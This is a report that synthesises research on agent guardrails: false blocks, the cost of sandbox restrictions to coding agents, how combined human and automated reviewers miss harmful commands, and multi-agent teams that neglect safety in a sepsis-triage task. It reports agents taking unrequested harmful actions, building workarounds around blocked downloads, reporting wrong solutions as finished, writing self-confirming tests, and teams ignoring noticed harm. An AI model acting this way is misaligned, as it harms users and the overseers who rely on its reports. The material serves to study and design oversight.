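People refuse harmless actions too. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to review every action refused 5.9% of the necessary ones. At that rate, a task with eleven necessary actions would have at least one refused about half the time.

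The calculation is too simple because it treats each block as independent. If a task requires a kind of action that the check tends to block, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first. A deterministic gate will always refuse the same call. False blocks therefore tend to cluster, so most runs have none and a few can't finish. Even if the average rate is 0.4%, there could be a type of task that the agent never completes.

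Tests with faulty tools give some idea of how interruptions affect consistency. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made each tool call fail or stall at random, with a probability of up to 60%. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded hardly changed, but the chance that all three did fell sharply. Even for Claude Opus 4.6, which coped best, the gap between the two measures grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points. Checking only that an agent can still do its job behind a new guardrail would miss this loss of consistency. However, a 60% failure rate is far higher than any sensible guardrail would cause, and Rabanser and colleagues found that most models cope well when 20% of calls fail.

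### What restrictions cost coding agents

The best measurement of how much firm limits reduce agents' performance comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, three times each, under three levels of restriction. At the lowest level, an agent had full control of its machine and an open network. At the middle level, it lost administrator rights. The strictest level also restricted it to an approved list of internet domains and let it write only to a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents weren't told about them, so an agent learned of a limit only when a command failed.

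All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose by 21.4%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. With three runs per task, small differences between agents don't mean much.

Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven tasks required something that the policy forbade. The researchers showed that the other 82 were still possible. Average success on these fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The agents hardly ever gave up early, but they more often ran out of time (16.4% of runs, up from 12.0%) or finished with a wrong solution (15.5%, up from 12.8%). A wrong solution is more worrying than a timeout for anyone who relies on the agent's report that it has finished.

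Errors in the benchmark caused a few losses. In one task, agents built the required tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the grading program looked for it elsewhere and failed every attempt. With a corrected grader, 80.6% of those attempts passed.

The strictest policy reduced agents' success mainly on tasks where the benchmark's own reference solution no longer worked. On the 50 of 82 tasks where that solution still worked, the success rate barely changed (73.8% to 71.8%). On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to 2.6 times its former level. A team can therefore estimate the effect of a new restriction by replaying its past solutions under it before running any agent.

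Davidovich and colleagues also ran one agent 100 times per condition on two tasks. The restrictions left its success rate at 84% on one task but cut it from 90% to 29% on the other, which would lower the chance of eight successes in a row from 43% to about 1 in 20,000. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as assembling a tool from source code when it couldn't download the tool.

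Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections, and the agent received only an error code each time. Giving a reason with each refusal, as Claude Code's reviewer does, might save an agent several useless attempts, but the study didn't test explanations. It also measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how much harm they would prevent. CaMeL, the design that fixes an agent's plan in advance, lowered task completion by 5 to 44 points in the tests described earlier, but it blocked nearly every planted instruction.

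Differences between products can easily distort comparisons of their guardrails. When Davidovich and colleagues moved GPT-5.6 Luna from OpenAI's harness, Codex, to xAI's, Grok Build, its success rate without restrictions fell from 71.9% to 34.5%, twice the drop caused by the strictest policy. Grok 4.5 scored 82.0% in Grok Build but 76.8% in Codex. These drops may occur because each harness is designed around its own company's models. A fair test should compare guardrails within the same harness.

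Unenforced rules can also make an agent perform worse. In Dhuri's study, Codex CLI's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7% when it read a rules file, because it followed a rule that conflicted with the task. The other three agents lost less than 2.5 points each. Codex CLI scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the loss came from the rules' content, not the extra reading. But Dhuri ran each case only once, so it's unclear how often Codex CLI would interpret the rule that way.

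The tests that Codex CLI wrote for its own code all passed. They couldn't reveal the misreading because the same misreading had shaped them.

### Why two checks catch less than expected

If one check misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, only 2% will get past both if the two checks fail independently. The share that gets past both is usually higher, because some actions are hard for any check to recognise.

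Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful commands are obvious and 20 are subtle. An automated reviewer misses 5% of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones, or 14 in all. A person misses 30% of the obvious ones and 90% of the subtle ones, or 42 in all. Multiplying the overall miss rates, 14% and 42%, suggests that about 6 commands will get past both. The actual number is 80 × 0.05 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 10, and nearly all of them are subtle.

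Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers allows a check on real decisions, since the testers and the automated reviewer judged the same commands.

| | Testers refused | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the reviewer missed, or 5%. We calculated this from Anthropic's counts. Because six is a small count, the true share could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. Even so, the testers seem to have been worse than usual at catching what the reviewer missed. Requiring both the testers and the reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

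The way a team combines two checks matters even more. If the reviewer had sent the 937 commands it flagged for blocking to the testers for a final decision, the testers would have stopped only 137, because they approved the other 800. That is fewer than they stopped alone. In practice, the prompt would probably mention the reviewer's warning, which might make people more careful. But in Yan's experiment, a model referred every unrequested action to the participants, and they still approved nearly half.

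Adding checks usually increases false blocks, in which a harmless action is stopped. Three checks that each block 2% of harmless actions, for unrelated reasons, would together block almost 6%. A team that adds a check similar to its existing ones may therefore gain little safety and still lose work to false blocks.

A second check is more useful if it uses different information than the first. For the branch deletion, GitHub's branch protection doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the user's request, and a colleague who still needs one of the branches knows something that no model could find out.

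### Harm in sessions that were already suspicious

Anthropic compared only real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 stood for damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

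These rates cover only flagged sessions. Most sessions are never flagged, so the overall rates must be far lower. The ratio between the overall rates is also uncertain, because Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session. If its safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rates of harm would be the same, not counting any harm that went unflagged.

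Session length probably has the opposite effect. People use auto mode for longer unattended runs, which give an agent more chances to do damage, so a per-action comparison might favour the reviewer more strongly. The best way to settle this would be to assign users to the two settings at random and examine a sample of all their sessions, flagged or not.

### Safeguards for teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide a task among several agents, which creates failures that checking each action separately can't catch. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000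 per patient on average.

Nobody could meet both the goal for catching sepsis and the goal for limiting cost. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between missing patients and overspending, and the researchers used a single agent's choice as their standard.

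A team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, missed more patients than a single agent did. The share of cases caught fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, by about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and by 1 to 5 with two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 points. Testing a model alone therefore doesn't show how a team of its copies will behave, and testing the team on one task doesn't show how it will behave on another.

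The main cause in the sepsis task was what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer finished its own part, and often no agent ran the whole program to see how many patients it missed. When an agent did notice the problem, it was less likely to fix it than a single agent would have been. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams. The gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These factors explained much less of the gap in the news task.

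Several natural remedies didn't reliably help, including a group chat, having agents review each other's work, and telling every programmer that it was responsible for the whole system's safety. Reviews were unreliable even when reviewers were told to consider how the complete system would behave.

The best remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to about the level of a single agent, even in the worst tenth of runs. On the news task, it brought teams within a few points of a single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. The safety lead alone was the next most reliable remedy on the sepsis task. The document alone helped a little, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they tested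 no more than before.

Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Claude models, and they used another Claude model to judge from the transcripts what each agent had tested or ignored. In a second test, on writing consulting proposals, teams also did better when the lead had authority over them, mainly with the older Claude Opus 4.1.

The document is a kind of rules file, and the lead is another agent that could neglect its duties, so neither is a guardrail in the strict sense. They helped because the team's failure was an omission. A gate that only blocks forbidden actions can't make an agent run a test that nobody thought to run. But a harness could block acceptance of the finished program until somebody had tested it on real patient records and the result had met a set standard. The study didn't include such a check, but it would turn part of the safety lead's job into a rule that the team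 couldn't overlook.
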